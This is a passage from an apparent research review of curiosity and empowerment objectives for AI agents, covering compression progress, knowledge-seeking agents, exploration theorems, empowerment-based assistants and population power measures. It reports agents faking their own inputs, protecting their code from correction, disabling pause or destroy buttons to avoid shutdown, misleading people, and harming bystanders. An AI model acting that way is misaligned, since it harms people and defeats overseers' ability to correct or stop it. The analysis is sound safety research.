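Hafner and colleagues accept this generality but still think the framework is useful for comparing objectives, because a designer who uses it must state the target and can then see which terms follow from it. They also hypothesise, more narrowly, that intelligent agents may use especially flexible world models as targets, and leave this for others to test. Reward has the same weakness, because any behaviour maximises a reward defined to favour exactly that behaviour. Neither framework predicts much unless someone specifies the target or the reward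 in advance.

When designers fine-tune a language model, they choose the reference model, the reward and the penalty before training starts. They can then use the formula to work out which replies should become common and how much variety should survive. GX-Chen and colleagues used it to explain a loss of variety that might otherwise have looked like a fault in the training algorithm, and to design a remedy.

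The claim about niches is harder to test because nobody has written down the target of an agent that would defend one. Suppose two designers each use a world model as the target. One trains the model on records in which the agent always stops when told to, and the other on records in which nobody ever tells it to stop. If the agents match these targets closely, the first should stop on command. The second agent's response depends on what its model predicts about a command that never appeared in the training records, and KL divergence alone doesn't determine that prediction.

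## Would a curious machine leave people alone?

Some optimists hope that curiosity would give a machine its own reason to keep people around. Schmidhuber expects curious AI to find life interesting, and Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a "maximally curious" AI would preserve humanity. Whether they are right depends partly on what "curious" means. Researchers have worked out how several idealised curious agents would behave, and the results give the optimists only limited support.

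### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that data become interesting to an observer while it is learning to compress them, or describe them in fewer bits. The reward is for the improvement in compression, not the level reached. Suppose an agent has recorded whether a lamp was on or off in each of 1,000 seconds, using 1 bit per second, and then notices that the lamp repeats a ten-second pattern. If a program for repeating a pattern takes 50 bits and the pattern itself takes 10, the agent can replace its record with 60 bits, which counts as 940 bits of progress. After that, the agent can get almost no further reward from the lamp. It would get no reward from a lamp that flickers at random, because it can't find a description much shorter than the record itself.

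In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define interestingness as expected future progress, because an agent choosing what to study next needs to know how much progress it will make, not how much it has made. They study how the shortest known description of some data shrinks as an agent spends more computing time on it. They prove that the main predictor of further progress is the gap since the last improvement, and that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially as the gap grows. Experiments with three simple kinds of universal computer showed the same trend.

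The proof is about strings of bits, but it suggests how a machine might lose interest in people. If its expected chance of a new insight into people halved after each month without one, that chance would fall to 1/4,096 of its starting value in a year. The machine could then turn to something else while it still had a lot to learn about people.

Interest also depends on what the observer already knows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what helps a person learn may not help a machine, because the two know different things and learn differently. They use this point to argue against relying on language models to judge what is interesting, but it also applies to the hope that machines will share our fascination with people. They allow that intelligent beings might eventually converge on a common idea of what is interesting.

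### Three claims in Musk's argument

In 2023, when his AI company xAI was new, Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes him at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk preferred giving an AI this goal to programming morality into it, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, and that curiosity was the best idea he had for making it safe.

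His conclusion depends on three claims: that people are interesting, that they are the most interesting use of the resources they need, and that being studied is good for them. The comparison with Mars supports only the first. Even then, the agent might be interested in only a few things about people. Alexander imagines a machine that finds fingerprints fascinating and food culture dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds people sludge.

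Keeping people alive takes land, energy and materials that the agent could use for other research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might scan everyone, run simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

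Suppose that studying a city gives an agent 100 bits of new knowledge a day at first, and that this rate halves every year. If another use of the site would give a steady 10 bits a day, that use becomes the better choice after about 3.3 years. The city might never become that dull, because people keep inventing things, but this argument holds only as long as the agent can't create something equally inventive with fewer resources.

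The claim that being studied is good for people is the weakest. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. He adds that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Similarly, a curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group.

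Curiosity can favour harmful experiments when their outcomes are less certain than those of harmless ones. Suppose an agent is 99% sure which of two ways a village would respond to a good harvest, but has no idea which of two ways it would respond to a famine. Arranging the harvest would give the agent about 0.08 bits of information on average, and causing the famine would give it 1 bit. Curiosity can also favour restraint, because interfering with people makes it harder to learn how they live when left alone. But once the agent has learned that, it has little more to learn except from new situations.

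Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. A machine that explored lost cities and distant moons in training might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could get most easily by emptying the solar system. Or it might care only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate matters. The drive an AI learns can differ from the objective it was trained on, and this is a problem for every plan to give an AI a goal.

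The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats xAI's chatbot, Grok, as an early example. In 2025, after xAI told it not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk attributed the problem to the underlying model rather than the instructions. The episode shows that developers have trouble getting the behaviour they intend, but it is weak evidence about curiosity because the instruction concerned what Grok should say, not what it should try to find out.

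### Manufacturing puzzles

Schmidhuber presented compression progress in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber offered it as the only goal an AI would need, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could earn far more reward than from science or art by building a machine that encrypts a simple stream of data with a secret key and later reveals the key.

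Suppose the machine encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the agent has to store about a million bits. When the machine reveals the key, the agent can replace those bits with the key and a short program that encrypts zeros. The agent has then made nearly a million bits of progress and can start again with a new key. Observing people is unlikely to yield as much progress, and the agent would have a reason to keep building more of these machines.

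The trick depends on the agent's limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power could try every possible key as the data arrived and find the short description at once, so it would make no progress when the machine revealed the key. But Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, and any real agent has this limit. An agent rewarded for information gain about how the world works would also get no reward from the machine once it understood how the machine generated keys, because new keys would add nothing to its knowledge of the rules.

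A designer could try to block the trick by counting the million bits of apparent noise as a loss when they arrive. Later progress would then only cancel that loss. But the same rule would penalise the agent for looking at anything new, which would bring back the dark-room problem.

### Agents that can fake their own inputs

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that has no reward or teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. The agent begins with every computer program that could describe its world, gives each a weight, and rules out those that conflict with what it sees. The less weight remains, the better the agent has done. If eight programs have equal weight, an experiment that rules out six leaves a quarter of the weight and is better than one that rules out four and leaves half.

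The agent's main attraction is that it should be hard to fool. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Orseau why such an agent would not feed itself pleasing inputs. Orseau answered that an agent can easily fake a reward but not new knowledge, because it already knows any information it would feed itself. Yudkowsky's machine still fools an agent with limited computing power, because the machine chooses a key that the agent doesn't know and can't work out.

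In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others, giving each a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its inputs before receiving them. They then considered what would happen if the environment could also rewrite the agent's code.

| What the agent seeks | With a delusion box | If the environment can also change its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Feeds itself the highest reward | Acts like an agent that wants only to survive |
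| Inputs showing that it has reached a goal | Fakes those inputs | Depends on the goal; it may find safety first and then fake the inputs |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, but blinds itself by using the box |
| Knowledge | Does not use the box consistently | Protects its code but keeps exploring |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box and 1 with it, it uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because inputs it wrote itself can't help it rule out possibilities about the outside world.

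Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designer intended. Most of their argument is informal rather than proved. This reliability gives people no extra protection, because an agent that can't satisfy itself with fake inputs has to keep investigating the real world, which includes people. To keep choosing well, it also has to stop its environment, including people who want to correct it, from changing its code.

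Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic worlds and that in other worlds it could get stuck watching random noise, the "noisy TV" problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent when the agent considers only deterministic environments, because its only uncertainty is then about which environment is the real one.

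Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an information seeker, rewarded for gaining information about which world it is in. They show that this agent ignores noise and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But a trap matters to the agent because it prevents further learning, so a disaster for people would not count as a trap if it left the agent with plenty to study.

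### Why exploring everything is dangerous

Curiosity can also endanger people by accident. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore in order to find reward. Their theorem concerns agents that eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment $\nu$:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

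Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the agent's expected future reward under its policy, and $V^*_{\nu}$ is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the same position. The requirement is weaker than it looks, because an agent that has fallen into a pit still satisfies it if nothing the agent could do from inside the pit would increase its expected reward.

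Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem's "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent's expected future reward in its true environment never approaches the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would have at least a certain chance of causing it.

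The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a wall a hundred times and gained nothing. There is a computable environment that has looked the same so far but gives the highest reward forever after the next jump. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can never stop jumping permanently. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

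Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means it can no longer find a way to destroy itself. They compare incapacitation to a hospital taking pens away from patients who might use them to harm themselves.

The paper concentrates on the agent's own destruction, but its theorem covers any event, including harm to other people. If an agent of this kind keeps getting chances to open a dam, it will eventually flood the valley, even without any wish to do so. The valley is safe only if the agent loses those chances for good, perhaps because people lock the controls or because the agent destroys itself first. The theorem doesn't determine which of these events will happen first, or when.

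Curiosity that fades doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss two agents that explore in bursts, during which they behave like Orseau's information seeker. The bursts become rarer because the agents have a finite amount to learn, but they never stop entirely. Most theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. People who share the agent's world can't rely on that assumption because death is irreversible.

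The theorem doesn't imply that every curious machine will cause a disaster, because an agent need not have the guarantee. AIXI lacks it, and may stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the reward given up. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is down to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying it, though it may miss the higher reward.

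An agent can also leave the exploring to someone it trusts. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They tested it in a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of hiding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and the three exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps.

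This protects people only from harm that the mentor would avoid. It also makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so when Mentee acts on what it has learned, it may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and cause a disaster.

### The objective and the agent's capability

Much of this dispute is about which kind of curiosity a machine would have. Yudkowsky's puzzle machine, for example, yields reward for compression progress but not for information gain about the rules of the world. A better objective can remove faults like this one and the attraction of noise, but it can't make being studied good for people, because none of these objectives gives any weight to their welfare. Removing the faults might even increase the danger, since an agent absorbed in static or puzzles it made itself isn't experimenting on anyone, although it might still compete with people for electricity.

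Whether people are the best use of the resources they take up depends more on the agent's capability. An agent that can't simulate a society has to learn about one from living people, and it may need them to keep it running. An agent that can scan people and build artificial societies may not need them at all. It can also cause more events, so it has more to try. More capability could help in some ways, because a better reasoner needs fewer experiments and foresees more of their effects. But we can infer little about a strong curious agent from the good behaviour of a weak one, because the strong agent has much better alternatives to people.

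Alexander admires the aim of understanding the universe and objects only to making it the whole plan. He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. Musk would not have that control if curiosity were the AI's final goal.

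## Can measures of influence be used to protect people?

A designer could penalise an agent for having too much influence, or reward it for increasing people's influence. Researchers have tried both, using measures similar to those that drive the agents in earlier sections.

### Limiting the agent's own influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of how machine-learning systems could cause accidents, suggests penalising an agent for its empowerment, the amount of information its actions can carry to its later inputs. The penalty might keep the agent out of situations where it could do a lot of damage, without the designer having to list every kind of damage in advance. It would also remove one reason to resist shutdown, since an agent that is switched off has zero empowerment and so incurs no penalty.

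Amodei and colleagues explain why the simple version fails. As with the dial and the dam, empowerment depends on how many different results an agent can produce, not on how large they are. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes adds at most 1 bit. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is very high, although it has affected only a notebook. The penalty can even encourage destruction, because an agent standing next to a vase can lower its future penalties by breaking the vase now, which removes the option of breaking it later.

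Attainable utility preservation avoids the vase problem by penalising changes in what the agent could achieve, whether up or down. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and subtracts a penalty from the task reward. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty is

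$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, and one of them needs the vase. Breaking the vase lowers the value of that goal from 10 to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the penalty is 2.5. Taking a master key that raises all four values from 4 to 10 gives a penalty of 6. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from destroying things or accumulating power. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents cautious but still useful, though only in small gridworlds.

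The penalty still measures the agent's abilities rather than other people's, so it can miss actions that restrict people. If an agent with a key locks a door, it can achieve as much as before and incurs no penalty, but everyone without a key is shut out. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism of attainable utility preservation and similar methods in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

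### Rewarding an agent for people's influence

*Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes measuring people's abilities directly. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani replace each law with a form of empowerment, so the robot keeps the person's empowerment high, stays responsive to the person's actions, and maintains its own empowerment. They demonstrated the idea in simple simulated scenarios. The approach is attractive because the robot doesn't need to understand human language or customs to tell that a locked door or an injury has left someone with fewer options.

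*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) added human empowerment to the reward of a learning assistant. Assistants usually guess what the person wants and help with that, but this approach, called goal inference, goes badly if the guess is wrong. The empowerment-based assistant did better than goal inference when the goal was ambiguous or the assistant had the wrong list of possible goals. Du and colleagues also tested it with people who shared control of a simulated lunar lander.

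The variance of the places a person would end up in after moving at random served as a proxy for exact empowerment, which was too slow to compute during training. The proxy can rank situations wrongly. A person equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor has 1 bit of options and a variance of 25. A person equally likely to end up at any of eleven evenly spaced points along it has more options, 3.46 bits, but a variance of only 10.

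Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead used effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. The assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, I(a^{H}_{t};\, s^{+} \mid s_{t})\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ is a later state. To estimate the mutual information, a network learns to tell states that really followed an action from states picked at random. The method beat earlier ones in gridworlds where obstacles blocked a simulated person, and it scaled to Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. All of these "people" except the ones flying the lander were programs.

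### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but continue past the point where they can predict what the programmer wants. The programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to repair the part based on a wrong assumption.

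Their method, Empower, treats the next token a programmer writes as an action, and the rest of the program as its outcome. The information that the action carries about the outcome can't exceed the entropy of the action, so a token that anyone could have predicted carries almost none. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer. To create training examples, the algorithm cuts an existing program at a random point and asks a language model how likely each possible continuation length is. It keeps the longest continuation whose negative log probability is below a threshold $\eta$:

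$$i^{*} = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far and $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model. With $\eta = 0.32$, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.92 and all four have 0.46. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop, without anyone having to rate its suggestions.

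Predictability is only a rough guide to influence. Low entropy guarantees that the programmer's next token matters little, but a token with high entropy may matter little too. For example, a programmer's choice between two variable names may be impossible to predict yet make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with one attempted solution. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulation. There it worked on 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and writing up to 10 tokens of its own per turn. The comparison assistants were the untrained models, with and without a cap on suggestion length, and models trained to continue for 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length.

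The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher, or nearly three times as high, with Empower than with an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations. Empower also scored higher on a measure that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program earns $0.999^{0.1R + 0.5W}$, where $R$ is the number of tokens the programmer read and $W$ the number they wrote, so a correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.86. Both the success rate and this score remained higher when Llama-3.3-70B replaced Gemma as the programmer, which makes it less likely that the assistant had merely learned patterns specific to Gemma.

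Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, one trained with Empower and one untrained and capped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
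| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$), but the preference for Empower probably isn't ($p = 0.015$). People preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions, but these averages suggest they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21.

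The study is weaker evidence about empowerment itself. The reported results don't cover whether participants solved more problems or had more control over the finished program. The comparison assistant had no training, so an assistant trained to be brief on some other principle might have done as well. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. At $\eta = 4$, a continuation qualifies if its probability is above about 6%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the assistant completes only what is obvious. Every task was a contest problem, where a program has one purpose and affects nobody else.

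### Helping one person at another's expense

Most work on human empowerment assumes that the assistant and one person are the only ones present. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its gridworlds, the assistant tries to increase the influence of one simulated person, the user, while the bystander pursues its own goal. The user and the bystander have no conflict of interest, because each earns a reward for reaching its own goal and both can occupy a shared goal at the same time.

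In one layout, the user begins trapped in a corner behind boxes, and the bystander's only way out is a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. It never pulls the box back, because its objective doesn't depend on the bystander's options.

Yang and colleagues found the same result with assistants of different abilities and with all four measures they tried: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, the number of places the user could reach, and the entropy of those places. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much, so limiting an agent's abilities may reduce its help more than its harm. Another assistant, which had no body, could move any box and freeze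 the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on. This raised the user's score, presumably because the bystander can block the user's way.

Yang and colleagues tested how common this was by moving the key and goal around the first layout to make 110 versions. The empowerment-maximising assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it. The bystander also lost influence in versions where the two people had different goals. The 96% applies to variations on a single layout, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would do harm elsewhere. The researchers designed the layouts by hand, with the user trapped at the start in the main examples, and they say that the effect depends on a bottleneck. But homes, hospitals and offices also have bottlenecks, such as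 corridors, shared budgets or a doctor's time.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. In one example layout, both still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether the user's loss counts as a failure depends on whom the assistant is for, and Yang and colleagues leave that question open. They also doubt that the remedy would scale to a crowd, because the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take.

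### Measuring power across a population

Another problem with adding up people's empowerment is that a large gain for one person can outweigh another person's loss of all theirs. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a measure to prevent this. Their 2026 paper derives a similar measure from a list of axioms, many of them borrowed from welfare economics.

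They begin with goals instead of information. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each person $h$ and goal $g$, the AI system estimates $C_h(g)$, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they were trying to, with later success counting for less in the 2026 version. The person's power is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{2}$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits under the new measure, which in a simple deterministic world equals their empowerment. Squaring the probabilities makes a difference when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person chooses which of two coins to toss, and each coin has its own two possible results. The result shows which coin the person tossed, so empowerment is 1 bit. But the person can bring about each of the four results only half the time, so the new measure gives $\log_2(4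 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, which seems closer to what people mean by power.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. The table applies it, with $\xi = 1$, to a case like the blocked hallway.

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
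| Frees the user and shuts the bystander in | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |
| Gives each of them one more binary choice | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |

An assistant maximising the sum has no preference between the last two actions and would choose either over doing nothing. An assistant maximising $P$ would rather do nothing than shut the bystander in, however much the user gained. Heitzig and Potham chose the 2025 value of $\xi = 1$ so that an AI system couldn't justify taking away one person's last binary choice by giving more power to someone else who already had at least as much.

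The protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. Their 2026 paper proves that it holds against $k$ other people, each starting with 1 bit, if $k$ is no more than $2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$ that is one person, so two people who each go from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits are enough to outweigh a third person's loss of their only choice. Protecting one person against a million others would take a $\xi$ of about 20, and the objective would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Some people may want that from a guarantee of rights, but it would leave the AI system with little reason to help anybody else.

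The measure gives more weight to a period of very low power than to an equally long period of high power, and it scores a safe prospect higher than a gamble with the same average. The AI system chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. The system works this way because fully maximising any imperfect measure may sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out.

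The objective may not account for which goals matter. Its sum counts every goal equally, including goals that nobody has. If each position of the dial counts as a goal, an AI system with this objective would give up a person's control of the dam to save their control of the dial. The axioms require only that the goals cover every possible state, so the result depends heavily on how finely the designer divides the world into goals.

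The evidence so far comes from one small experiment in the 2025 paper, as the 2026 paper is theoretical. A simulated person was behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way. The experiment couldn't test the treatment of inequality because it included only one person.

### The assumed model of human behaviour

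Whether a person could reach a goal depends on how they would go about it, so the AI system needs a model of human behaviour. In the 2025 version's model, people act partly from habit and social norms and partly by choosing better options more often than worse ones. They also plan as if the robot might take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this last assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. The robot can raise its score by committing to a predictable response, for example by labelling its buttons truthfully, because people are then better able to get what they want.

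The 2026 version takes as given a model of what people with each possible goal would do in each situation, including how they would react to what the robot has already done. The robot forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have. Because the model allows for human mistakes, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation. In a simple case where the person picks the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, waiting for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers that chance slightly.

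Allowing for mistakes also limits how many options the robot offers. If a parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the right option from a menu, the highest-scoring menu has about $e^{\beta} - 1$ options, or 19 when $\beta = 3$. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But a person choosing from those 19 options gets the one they wanted only 53% of the time, and a more reliable person would still succeed only about half the time with the menu that scores highest for them. With five options, the person with $\beta = 3$ would succeed 83% of the time, yet the measure ranks the 19-option menu higher.

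An error in the model makes this much worse. If the robot's model sets $\beta$ to 5 when the true value is 3, the robot offers 147 options and the person picks the right one about 12% of the time. The robot would still record a large increase in human power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people, and they call for independent teams to look for such failures.

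The objective has no term for the robot's own power, but it can still lead the robot to protect itself. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently remove the help it gives people. If people rely on it enough, or are likely enough to press the buttons, it may disable the pause button too. The more useful the robot is, the stronger its reason to resist, and it would give that reason honestly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could reduce people's dependence by making the robot plan as though it might one day start acting at random or against people, but they haven't tested this.

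Their analysis also predicts that the robot might mislead people about one another. If everyone in a group would cooperate only because they wrongly expected the others to, this false belief could give them all more power by this measure, so the robot would have a reason to encourage it. A penalty for false beliefs might help, but it would have to outweigh the gain.

### Does empowering people make it unnecessary to learn their values?

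According to one ambitious argument, an AI system can be safe without a detailed model of human values if it empowers people to pursue their own goals. Values are complicated, differ from person to person, and will probably change a great deal over the centuries. But knowledge, health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, and the further ahead people plan, the more the best plans for different goals have in common. An AI system that gives people more of these things therefore helps them whatever they turn out to want.

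According to the argument, estimating people's power may also take little extra technical work. A highly capable AI system will need a model of itself and other agents, and some way to estimate its own power, since power is useful to it too. A designer could then use the same method to estimate people's power instead. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to dispute at least one of three premises: that power is useful for most goals, that an AI system would benefit from estimating its own power, or that it would model other agents.

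The first part does not give the argument enough support. Power is useful for most goals because people can use it up to achieve them. In the earlier hall example, a person who wants to leave for good would lose 3 bits by doing so. An AI system that maximises the person's options would keep the exits open but try to persuade the person never to use them. People also choose marriage, parenthood and retirement, even though all three close off options.

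People also value some things for their own sake, above all enjoyment and freedom from suffering. Suppose someone can reach 1,024 different futures, and only one of them is free of pain. Losing that future lowers their empowerment by 0.0014 bits, the same as losing any other. A person in constant pain with 1,024 options also scores higher than a person in comfort with 512.

Defenders of the argument reply that enjoyment and power are less separate than this suggests. Animals couldn't evolve to plan for reproduction decades ahead, so they evolved drives that are useful along the way, such as curiosity, play and the pursuit of status. Much of what people enjoy in a video game, for example, is getting better at controlling it. On this view, the values that depart furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change in the long run, so building them into an AI system risks making a mistake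 permanent. The defenders accept that an AI system with this objective might eventually change people's minds and bodies, and that some present values could be lost, but they expect most to survive.

The reply works fairly well for play and curiosity but less well for pain. Evolution may have produced pain because it is useful, but people want to avoid it even when it no longer serves any purpose. A forecast that our descendants will care less about suffering isn't a reason to ignore it now. In practice, empowering people would often also mean relieving their pain, because severe pain limits what people can do and powerful people can usually get treatment. But when the two aims conflict, an objective made only of empowerment gives no weight to relieving pain for its own sake.

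Another objection is that control in the information-theoretic sense can be useless to the person who has it. Suppose someone is forced to sit at a keyboard, and a machine encrypts what they type and uses the result to decide the future of the world. Every keystroke leads to a different future, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they can't tell which key leads where. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better, because a person who can't work out the code can't reach the goals they choose. It doesn't account for people who would rather have less power, perhaps because they don't want to be able to destroy a city by mistake or because they want others to have a say.

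Even if the objective were right, people would find it hard to check that an AI system had it. A system whose objective is to empower people can do more for them once it has resources of its own, so at first it may behave much like a system whose objective is to gain power for itself. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent, and say that their own method doesn't carry this risk because it concerns the human's empowerment. That is true of a coding assistant that learns when to stop typing, but it is less reassuring for a system that acts in the world. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot doing research for people might gain more power than the people do, because only the robot could understand some of the results.

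Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI system starts by treating all goals alike and gradually gives more weight to the ones people seem to have. The dam would then count for more than the dial, and relief from pain for more than an arbitrary alternative. But those weights are a model of what people value, and the system would have to learn that model and could get it wrong.

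## Do today's language-model agents show such drives?

Developers add curiosity and entropy bonuses when they train language models, but most of these bonuses measure the text a model writes, not what it learns about the world. Some language-model agents have also sought information and access outside their tasks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models trained with an intrinsic bonus gather more influence, avoid shutdown more often or stray further from their tasks than models trained without one.

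### Bonuses for unusual text

A common way to train a language model to reason is to give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and a correct answer earns task reward. This training often leads to "entropy collapse", in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links severe collapse to poor calibration, which means the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

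Exploration bonuses are one remedy. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for responses to which it gave low probability. For a question $q$ and a response of $T$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the bonus is

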